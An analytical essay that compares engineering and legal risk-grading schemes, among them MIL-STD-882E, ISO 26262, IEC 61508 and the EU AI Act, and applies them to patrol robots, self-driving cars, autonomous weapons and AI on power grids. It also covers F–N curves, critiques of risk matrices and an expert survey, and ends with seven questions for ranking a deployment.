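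The standard also has six levels of probability, including Eliminated, which is for hazards that no longer exist. For the other five, a table converts each combination of severity and probability into a risk level of Low, Medium, Serious or High. An appendix gives suggested numbers for these five probability levels. A Frequent accident has a probability of at least one in 10, a Probable one at least one in 100, an Occasional one at least one in 1,000, a Remote one at least one in a million, and an Improbable one less than one in a million.

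The invented patrol robot fails to detect one person in 10,000 and hits three people a year over an assumed working life of five years. A driverless car with roughly Waymo's rate of pedestrian injury crashes would hit a pedestrian once in 700 years of driving, if it covered 55,000 miles a year. At 30 mph, about 7 per cent of the people it hit would die.

| Machine and outcome | Severity | Expected number in five years | Probability | Risk level |
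|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bruises somebody | Negligible | 14.5 | Frequent | Medium |
| Robot breaks a bone | Marginal | 0.5 | Frequent | Serious |
| Robot kills somebody | Catastrophic | 0.005 | Occasional | High |
| Car kills a pedestrian | Catastrophic | 0.0005 | Remote | Serious |

The robot gets a worse grade than the car because it hits people 2,100 times as often. The robot's figures are invented, so the comparison shows how the scale works but is not evidence about real robots. Both machines could kill someone, which puts them in the top category of severity, so only probability separates them. If the car hit 15 people in five years, as the robot does, it would kill one of them on average.

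Small changes in the inputs can change the grade. At 35 mph, 19 per cent of the pedestrians would die, which raises the probability of a death to Occasional and the car's risk level to High. The Remote level covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so at 30 mph the car could become nearly 500 times safer and still be rated Serious. According to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose these thresholds, and the one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed impossible to approach.

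The choice of unit matters even more. The Department of Defense lets engineers calculate probability per lifetime, per year, per mile or per hour, if they record which they used. If the robot works 3,000 hours a year, it has about one chance in three million of killing somebody in any given hour. Measured per hour, a death is therefore Improbable and the risk is Medium, although the robot is just as dangerous as before. Two grades are comparable only if engineers calculated both the same way.

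A risk graded High is allowed only if an official with the right authority formally accepts it, and a representative of the users agrees, before anyone is exposed to it.

### Grading software without a probability

The Department of Defense grades software on an index from 1 to 5, based on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4 they only need to run safety tests, and at index 5 they don't need to do any safety analysis or testing.

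If someone could die because the detection software missed them, the software gets index 1 in both the robot and the car. The index stays at 1 even if an independent safeguard, such as a bumper, has time to intervene. It drops to 2 if somebody else has to complete each command and there are independent backups. If the worst possible outcome were a broken bone, the index would be 3 with or without the bumper.

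Software can also reach index 1 without controlling anything. The category for software with an independent safeguard also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately, because an accident may follow if the display fails. The alarm program that stalled in Ohio in 2003 arguably fits this category, so the index avoids the weakness EPRI's tiers would have if they graded by autonomy alone.

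This approach avoids inventing a failure rate for software. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) suggests in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that severity alone could measure software risk, as it does in aviation. But the index prescribes an amount of work, and that work may not make a learned system safe, because reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will respond to, for example, a child in an unusual costume.

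### What controllability means without a driver

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, for giving little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. It proposes using it alongside ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles.

A maker rates each dangerous situation on three factors. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may well not survive. Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability is C1 if at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could. (Each factor also has a zero class, which needs no safety grade.)

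Engineers look up the grade in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means grade D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* describes the grade as the product of the three factors, which would be wrong if taken literally. S3, E4 and C1 multiply to 12, as do S2, E2 and C3, but the first set is grade B and the second is grade A.

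Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* gives two examples. A speedometer that shows zero when the driver sets off in the morning may need only quality management, because the driver can easily notice and drive more carefully. Brake failure at high speed may be grade D.

The grades below apply the same method to a machine that fails to detect a person. The patrol robot's grades are only illustrative because it isn't a road vehicle.

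| Machine | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, adult in its path | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Patrol robot, small child in its path | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Car at 35 mph, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Car at 35 mph, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Car with no driver, motorways only | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

Nine out of ten adults step out of the robot's way, which is just enough for C2. A small child may not, and half the falls in Paez-Granados and Billard's tests with a child-sized dummy would probably have caused a serious head injury. The robot's grade is therefore two steps higher when the person in its path is a small child rather than an adult. Keeping the driverless car on motorways lowers its grade by two steps because it seldom meets pedestrians there, though any it did hit would be even more likely to die.

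EE World defines controllability as the likelihood that a typical driver can prevent the injury. Autonomous Vehicle International counts a driver's or passenger's ability to override the automation, but a robotaxi passenger usually can't brake. ISO's wider definition includes the timely reactions of anyone involved, so a pedestrian who jumps aside may count. But a car at 35 mph covers its last 16 metres in one second, and a pedestrian who trusts it to stop may not jump. Controllability for a driverless car is therefore usually rated C3.

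Engineers grade the system as if its own safety mechanisms, such as an automatic emergency brake, were absent. The grade then determines how rigorously they must develop those mechanisms. Without a driver, safety therefore depends more on the equipment.

Makers can also overestimate human drivers. The Uber car in Tempe had a safety operator who could have braked in time if she had been watching the road. An engineer who assumed that nine operators in ten would be watching would have rated the situation C2, perhaps wrongly. Van Eikema Hommes recommends experiments to collect better data on exposure and controllability.

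ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's normal performance. This gap matters more for learning systems. A broken camera counts as a malfunction, but a neural network that runs as built and still fails to recognise a pedestrian does not. A maker could therefore meet every requirement of ISO 26262 with a detector that is bad at recognising children. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

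### Failure rates in IEC 61508

ISO adapted its car standard from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a target failure rate. These are the targets for a safety function in frequent or constant use:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures if running constantly |
|---|---|---|
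| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | More than 11 years |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in a million | More than 110 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | More than 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | More than 11,000 years |

A function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, is instead graded by its chance of failing when needed. That chance must be below one in 10 for SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

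Our patrol robot misses 30 people in 3,000 hours, or one every 100 hours. It would have to miss people 1,000 times less often to reach even SIL 1. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, the maker would have to test the robot for 300,000 hours without it missing anyone, which would take one robot 100 years at 3,000 hours a year.

The comparison overstates what the numbers cover, however, because they mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of development and checking. If the robot's emergency stop had a high SIL, the motors would very probably cut out when they received the signal, but we would still know little about how often a neural network fails to send it.

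### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk much as engineers do, as probability and severity combined. But lawmakers banned some practices and listed the uses they consider high-risk, so nobody has to calculate probability or severity to classify a system. Makers of high-risk systems must meet duties that include managing risks, keeping technical records and designing the systems so that people can oversee them.

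One of the Act's lists includes safety components used in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as water-pressure monitors. Software that warns of overloaded lines would probably qualify, but software that routes power might not if the grid can't run without it, even though its mistakes could start a blackout.

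AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under certain EU safety laws. In the 2024 text, these laws cover lifts, toys, medical devices and machinery, among other things.

Cars are in a separate part of the product list, together with aircraft, trains and ships, and the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly. The European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rules under the laws on vehicle approval, so a robotaxi company's obligations come mainly from vehicle law.

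A patrol robot of any weight may be high-risk if it identifies people from a distance by their faces, because that is a listed use. A robot that compared shoppers' faces with pictures of known thieves would probably qualify. The same robot without face recognition could knock over a toddler just as easily, but it would be high-risk only if it met the conditions for products.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company.

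The EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents come closer to a ranking of harm than its risk classes do. In the 2024 text, makers of high-risk systems normally have up to 15 days to report an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines may reflect how urgently the authorities need to act more than how bad the harm is. Still, a blackout counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

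Most of these duties do not apply yet. An EU package of amendments called the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as safety components of a power grid | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, products under other safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
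| Machinery Regulation | 14 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |

### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety rules for machines and should cover most patrol robots sold there. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", its maker must have an independent body assess it. This requirement would apply to a learned system that stops the robot before it hits somebody, but not to one that only plans its patrol route.

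The maker must also consider hazards that could arise as the machine learns in use and its behaviour changes in the ways the maker intends. The machine must not act outside its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

It is less clear whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving". If the term covers only models that learn in use, the special treatment may not apply to most current robots, even though a frozen detector can also miss a child.

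### Schemes made for AI

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. An assessor separately rates the need for protection as low, medium or high in six areas: fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each rating depends on how much damage a malfunction or a breach of the requirements could do. The assessor does not consider the probability of that damage at this stage.

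A low rating lets the assessor skip the subject. Reliability can never be rated low, because an application whose errors had no consequences could be replaced by one that produces random answers. An assessor might rate a patrol robot high for data protection, because of its cameras, and medium for safety, and do the reverse for a grid program. Separate ratings give a fuller picture than a single grade, but they make applications harder to rank because the catalogue has no rule for weighing a loss of privacy against an injury. Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds, since one suited to a handwriting program could be far too lax for a car.

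In the SAFE AI Foundation preprint *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers that determine who may use an AI system and on what terms. They grade each system separately on its capability, autonomy, the consequences in the domain where it works, and its purpose and safety record. Autonomy has five levels. A system at level 0 only answers prompts, one at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, and one at level 4 can acquire resources or modify its own deployment.

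Separating autonomy from consequences is a real improvement, but the consequences have no scale. Toh and Jain simply list domains such as critical infrastructure, defence and aviation, much as the *Loss of Control Playbook* does with its high-stakes contexts. The system's tier is then the highest that any of the four measures gives it:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

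This rule prevents one serious danger from disappearing in an average, but it also puts very different machines in the same tier. A program that advises grid operators would be in Tier 3, the most restricted, because of its domain. A drone that chose its own targets would be there because of both its domain and its autonomy. A patrol robot would also be there, because Toh and Jain place any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3. They designed the tiers for access to AI models, so applying them to physical machines stretches the scheme. A scale for physical harm would need to include weight and speed.

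### What the grades leave out

| Scheme | Many copies failing together | Cascades | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Counts accidents across a fleet, but not whether they coincide | Optional analysis of linked systems | Mostly excluded |
| ISO 26262 | Ignores the number of cars | Covers links between systems in a car | Excluded |
| IEC 61508 | Covers shared causes within a safety system, not across a fleet | Stops at the equipment concerned | Mostly excluded |
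| EU AI Act | Class of a listed use doesn't depend on the number of copies | Lists some infrastructure | Bans some harmful practices, excludes military uses |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | No separate grade | Leaves out how several AI components interact | Covers attacks on the system |
| Toh and Jain | Aims to stop dangerous models from spreading | Lists critical domains | Covers misuse |

Most of the grades don't account for how many copies of a system are in use. ISO tells makers not to consider how many vehicles carry a system when they rate exposure. This saves them from regrading a component each time they sell another thousand cars, but a fault that stops one car in traffic then gets the same grade as one that stops a hundred at once, as in Wuhan. The military standard describes probability for a whole fleet as well as for a single item. But "will occur several times" could mean one accident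 a year for five years or five on the same afternoon, and only the second might overwhelm a hospital.

Cascades are also hard to grade because engineers assign grades to one machine at a time. The Department of Defense offers a separate analysis for systems that depend on one another, but it is required only if the contract specifies it. Even with this analysis, engineers would grade a possible blackout across half a continent as Catastrophic, the same severity as the loss of one $10 million aircraft.

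The military standard has moved a little closer to counting intended harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added a definition of civilian harm. The definition covers civilian deaths, injuries and property damage from military operations, whether or not a weapon malfunctioned, and, where practicable, damage to the essential services civilians depend on. The plan behind the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. An abort feature would shorten the correction time of a weapon like the Harpy, which its user may be unable to recall.

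However, the changes Hales lists don't alter the definition of a mishap, which still covers mainly unintentional harm. Engineers must now identify any requirements for protecting civilians, but it is unclear how far civilian deaths from an attack that went as planned would affect a weapon's risk level.

### Why a legal class is not a measure of severity

The EU's AI Act generally classifies software that sorts job applications as high-risk, but it doesn't classify a drone that hunts people for an army. Both results are reasonable as law. A biased hiring program can seriously harm people's lives. Lawmakers excluded the drone because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and because they considered international law a better framework for regulating military AI, not because they concluded that the drone was safer.

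The high-risk class also covers harms of very different sizes. A system that could wrongly reject one applicant is in the same class as one whose failure could endanger a city's electricity supply. Their makers must take measures that suit the risk, so the work may differ greatly, but we can't tell from the class alone which system could do more harm.

Suppose a company sells the same person-detection program in a patrol robot and a military drone. In the robot, the program stops the wheels when somebody is in the way, and the Machinery Regulation may require an independent assessment. In the drone, it picks out people to attack, so a false detection might lead to somebody's death, while a missed one might spare a life. Yet neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation, which excludes weapons, applies to the drone.

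## Which use ranks worst, and by what measure?

The table ranks the four uses by the harm they do, where the evidence allows, because we can't work out which is worst from engineering grades or legal classes. 1st is the worst. Measured entries come from public records of actual events, while estimated entries depend on a model or an assumption. "Unknown" means nobody has published enough to support even a rough figure.

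| Setting | Worst outcome on record | Worst credible outcome | Expected harm per year | Compared with the person or machine replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol and delivery robots | 3rd: broken bones, or up to nine people hurt at once (measured) | 4th: several deaths (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Self-driving cars | 2nd: one death (measured) | 3rd: dozens of deaths (estimated) | About 140 injury crashes at Waymo alone (estimated) | 82% fewer injury crashes at Waymo (estimated) |
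| Autonomous weapons | 1st: two deaths (measured) | 1st: a war (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Learning systems on power grids | 4th: no known case (measured) | 2nd: thousands of deaths (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |

Weapons rank narrowly worst by deaths in a single incident. A Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, killing its crew of two, though soldiers launched the missile themselves. If we exclude shots that a person approved, weapons and cars tie at one death. Learning systems on grids rank last because no public investigation has attributed a blackout to one. If we counted all grid software, grids would rank worst, because the alarm program in Ohio contributed to a blackout that killed about 90 people in New York City alone.

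Estimates of the worst credible outcomes are rough. If a faulty update reached 3,900 self-driving cars and one in 100 killed somebody before the company withdrew the fleet, 39 people would die. A blackout affecting 50 million people would kill 550 at New York's 2003 rate, and 5,500 if several days of severe cold made the rate ten times as high. Weapons rank first only if we accept that a mistaken shot could start a war, and the evidence for that is mostly war games. Without escalation, the earlier example of 1,000 faulty drones gives 1,000 deaths, fewer than the 5,500 from a blackout in severe cold, so grids rank first.

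Only self-driving cars have a usable figure for yearly harm. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault, or about 140 a year at their present mileage. Cars therefore have the highest yearly harm that we can estimate, but that total depends on how much they are used as well as how dangerous they are. They are also the only one of the four with good evidence that they hurt fewer people than what they replace.

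### A case where the ranking reverses

Suppose one use of AI kills 50 people every year, while another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. The second kills ten people a year on average, so the first is five times worse by expected harm. But the second is 200 times worse by worst credible outcome.

The second use would probably look harmless in the record, because over 30 years it has a 97 per cent chance of killing nobody, while the first use kills 1,500 people.

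The comparison also depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure. If the true chance were one in 200, both uses would kill 50 people a year on average. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, 30 years without a disaster put the upper bound on the yearly chance at one in ten, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. It would take about 600 clean years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below one in 200. For a new technology, the ranking by expected harm may therefore rest on an estimate that nobody can check.

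### Curves of frequency and deaths

Engineers can show both small and large accidents on one graph, called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, how often accidents kill N or more people.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve* works through a system with two possible accidents. One kills ten people and has a yearly probability of one in 100, while the other kills 100 and has a probability of one in 1,000. The curve starts at 0.011, because either accident kills at least one person. It stays there up to ten deaths, drops to 0.001 and stays there up to 100, then falls to zero. The area under it is

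10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2

which is also the expected number of deaths per year, 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100. Engineers usually plot these curves on logarithmic scales, so it is hard to judge the area by eye.

If one use's curve lies above another's for every number of deaths, the use with the higher curve is worse no matter how much extra weight we give to large accidents. In the reversal example, the curves cross. If the first use kills its 50 people in a single accident each year, its curve stays at one accident a year up to 50 deaths and then drops to zero. The second use's curve is a thousand times lower but extends to 10,000 deaths. To rank the two, we have to decide how much the rare accidents with more than 50 deaths should count.

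Regulators have used such graphs to decide what is safe enough. TU Delft describes a plan for petrochemical tanks on soft ground in Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could damage them. The project team persuaded the regulator by plotting the tanks' calculated risk beside the risks of engineering works around the world. This argument works only if society has accepted those other risks, and people may not know about them.

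PSI's *Accident Risk Assessment* explains that analysts can draw an F–N curve from past accidents or from a probabilistic model. A long accident record helps a great deal. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses accidents from 1967 to 2001 to compare British railways with road and air transport. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) uses 53 years of data. There had been no fatal collision, derailment or overrun for 12 years, but it still estimates 0.17 such accidents a year, or about one every six years. At that rate, 12 years without one would happen by chance about 13 per cent of the time. None of our four settings has a comparable record, so the right-hand end of each curve, which covers the deadliest accidents, would have to come from a model.

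### One large accident or many small ones

The area under an F–N curve gives every death the same weight, but many people think one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. A common way to express this is to count an accident with N deaths as N^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 2, one accident with 100 deaths counts as 10,000, while 100 accidents with one death each count as 100 in total.

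A much smaller exponent is enough to reverse our earlier ranking. If the first use's 50 victims die separately, they count as 50 whatever α is. The second use's average is 0.001 × 10,000^α, which exceeds 50 once α is above about 1.17.

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths can adequately measure an accident's impact on society, partly because an accident can also signal future trouble. The Uber crash in Tempe, for example, killed one person but helped to end the company's self-driving programme.

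*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of 19 results, 13 went against the common view that people are especially averse to disasters that kill many at once, three supported it and three were mixed. In most studies, most people chose a gamble over a certain loss of some lives with the same average loss, even though the gamble could kill more. They were perhaps hoping that nobody would die.

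Wording strongly affects these choices. An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a disease that threatened to kill 600. When the options were worded as deaths, 78 per cent preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. When the same options were worded as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain one. The survey choices were also hypothetical, and few people have practice deciding for a whole society. The surveys are weak evidence about what a regulator should do, though they cast doubt on the claim that the public simply wants large accidents to count for more.

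The better argument for giving large accidents extra weight is their effect on the survivors. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a government faces three problems. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the last has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. All three kill 200 people on average, but Sunstein would deal with the last one first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people.

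Deaths that happen together can also be less bad. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together. Each person's chance of survival is the same as if they split up, but it is much less likely that some will be left to mourn the others.

It is not always clear what counts as one accident either. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares the 155 deaths in a train accident at Kaprun, Austria, with the same number of deaths spread over many road accidents. He suggests we might see the road deaths as one catastrophe if a single decision, such as raising the speed limit, caused them. A faulty update that led to 155 fatal robotaxi crashes over four months would be similar. An ordinary accident curve would show 155 accidents with one death each, although they all had the same cause.

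It seems best to count the additional harm of a large accident directly. If a blackout overwhelms hospitals, the death toll should include patients who die for lack of treatment. If it also brings down a government, we should describe that harm separately. Applying an exponent to the death toll would hide these judgements in one number, and would give every accident with 100 deaths the same weight whether or not the hospitals could cope.

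### What is wrong with risk matrices?

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, such as the American military standard's table of severity and probability. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published an influential critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

Cox's first complaint is that the cells are so coarse that two very different risks can tie, as one death and a thousand can in the military table. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten.

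Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company classes an accident as frequent if its yearly probability is above 0.5 and severe if it costs more than $500,000. The matrix rates an accident High if it is both, Medium if it is only one, and Low if it is neither.

| Accident | Yearly probability | Cost | Matrix rating | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot breaks a window | 0.65 | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
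| Robot damages a lift | 0.35 | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Robot starts a fire | 0.10 | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The matrix gives its lowest rating to the damaged lift, the accident with the highest expected cost. If the company could afford to prevent only one of the three accidents, it would have a one-in-three chance of picking the lift at random, but no chance of picking it by following the matrix.

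The ratings go wrong here because the more expensive accidents are also the rarer ones. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity rise together, but "worse than useless" when one rises as the other falls. The second pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. We should expect it when we compare robots that often bump into people with grids that seldom collapse, so a matrix is a particularly poor tool for ranking our four settings.

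In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested how much this matters in practice. They used a matrix and Canadian frequency data to rate 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The worse infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency. Even so, every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every one rated low. However, the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest.

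The wrong order Cox described appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. Two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, got a medium rating, while a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 stayed in the low category. The test is small, and the researchers chose the severity scores themselves. It shows that a matrix can rank risks sensibly even under the conditions Cox warned about, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

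Vatanpour and colleagues argue against abandoning matrices. They think a matrix can help staff discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, as long as it informs decisions without dictating them. They also describe a fix used in Alberta, where drinking-water managers score frequency and severity numerically, then multiply the scores to determine the rating. This method would rank our three robot accidents correctly, but only if the scores were accurate.

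A company that buys safeguards in order of rank can choose badly even if the ranking is correct. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this can happen when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose two safeguards each prevent ten deaths if the robots' cameras are at fault, which has a 50 per cent chance, and otherwise do nothing. A third has an independent 45 per cent chance of preventing ten deaths. The company can afford two. The camera safeguards rank highest, but buying both leaves a 50 per cent chance of preventing no deaths. Buying one of them and the third safeguard reduces that chance to 27.5 per cent, while the average number of deaths prevented drops only from 10 to 9.5.

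### What 272 experts ranked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to rank the dangers of AI, covers 24 kinds of risk rather than particular uses of AI. The study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

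The experts rated each risk in their own area of expertise by dividing 100 percentage points among five severity levels, according to how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. The full scale covers ten types of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Damage to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most a brief local power cut |
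| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Several countries without power |

The Iberian blackout shows how hard it is to use such a scale. Its eight confirmed deaths put it at level 3, the estimate of 167 extra deaths puts it at level 4, and the loss of power in two countries arguably puts it at level 5. Level 4 would also include both 100 deaths and a million, which is the coarseness that Cox criticised.

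If governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, the experts expected the worst harm from dangerous AI capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. The average scores of these five ranged only from 3.49 to 3.44, so their order means very little. The estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 differed somewhat more, from about 21 per cent both for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks to 13 per cent for false information. With cost-effective safety measures, the experts lowered their estimate for the two risks at 21 per cent to 12 per cent each.

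These percentages are opinions and may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. A financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also counted as a catastrophe, even without a million deaths.

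The study's categories cut across our four settings, so we can't use them to rank the settings. A patrol robot that fails to detect a child and a grid program that misreads a sensor both belong under "lack of capability or robustness". The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers deliberate use, which we have mostly excluded, and ranges from a state's autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot. The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were, and put national security near the top. But transport, utilities, shops and warehouses are all in one sector, so the ratings can't separate a robotaxi from a power grid.

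### The place can matter more than the machine

Ranking whole settings also hides large differences within each one. In the table below, the death rates for the car are the IIHS figures for pedestrians, and the other numbers are invented.

| Failure | Who is hit | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes the wrong object on a nearly empty sea | A boat with five people, one time in 1,000 | 0.005 |
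| Car runs into a crowd at 20 mph | Ten people, each with a 1% risk of death | 0.1 |
| Car runs into a crowd at 35 mph | Ten people, each with a 19% risk of death | 1.9 |
| The same missile strikes a bus | 30 people, all of whom die | 30 |

On average, a failure of the car at 35 mph kills 380 times as many people as a failure of the missile at sea. But the missile's failures are 6,000 times as deadly in a town as at sea. A regulator who knew only that one machine was a weapon and the other a car could easily rank them wrongly.

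Grid programs vary at least as much in the harm they can do. One that forecasts demand for a single office block can do little, while one that switches high-voltage lines might contribute to a blackout in several countries. So it makes more sense to rank particular deployments than types of machine.

### Seven questions for ranking a deployment

The following list combines the evidence and arguments in the comparison so far. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether different people using it would reach the same ranking.

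1. Which harms count, and does intended harm count?
2. What can the system move, switch or fire, and which people act on what it tells them?
3. Who is within reach, or depends on the equipment it affects?
4. How much can it do before somebody stops it?
5. How many copies could fail together, and could the failure spread to other systems?
6. How often does it fail, and is that figure measured, estimated or unknown?
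7. Who or what would do the job otherwise, and how much harm would that do?

The failure rate comes late because it is usually the hardest to find. Questions 2 to 5 concern the size of the harm, and an engineer can often answer them from the design and the planned location before the machine has a track record. The fourth question resembles persistence, one of the measures Stix and colleagues use to grade losses of control over AI. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

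An armed patrol robot is a useful test case because it is both a security robot and an autonomous weapon. Our hypothetical robot resembles the current K5 and patrols a shopping centre with a pistol that holds 15 rounds and can fire one a second. We count all deaths and injuries except those of people the owner meant the robot to shoot, such as attackers.

The pistol changes the answer to the second question. An 8-gram bullet at 350 metres per second has about 490 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times as much as the robot at top speed, and it strikes an area smaller than a fingertip. A low speed limit and a soft bumper keep an unarmed robot fairly safe, but they don't make a bullet less dangerous. The gun also lets the robot harm anyone in its line of sight, not just the people beside it.

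How much harm an armed robot can do before anyone intervenes depends on how its owner sets up human control. A guard who has to approve each shot can stop the robot after one mistake. If he only watches and takes three seconds to react, it can fire about three times. With nobody watching, it can empty the magazine in 15 seconds and perhaps kill 15 people. The worst credible outcome of a collision with the unarmed robot was one death.

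Suppose 500 of these robots each meet people 300,000 times a year, as in the first patrol robot example, and mistake one person in a million for an attacker. Together they would wrongly decide to fire 150 times a year. If guards rejected nine out of ten of these decisions, the robots would still shoot 15 innocent people a year, and if a third of the victims died, there would be five deaths. The same number of unarmed robots would kill one person every two years. Many of the mistakes might also happen at once. If a realistic toy gun became popular one Christmas, every robot could misjudge the children carrying it in the same week, and a guard who saw only a blurred picture might approve the shots.

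All of these rates are invented, so the answer to the sixth question is unknown. But even if the armed robots mistook only one person in ten million for an attacker, they would kill as many people as the unarmed ones, and their worst credible outcome would still be much worse. The armed robot should therefore rank with the weapons, although it looks like a patrol robot and moves at walking pace.

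The last question could still change the decision to use the robot. If the robot replaced an armed guard, its maker would need to know how often such guards shoot the wrong person and how often they stop a real attack. An unarmed robot that calls a guard may be a fairer comparison, since it can also raise the alarm but has no gun to fire by mistake.
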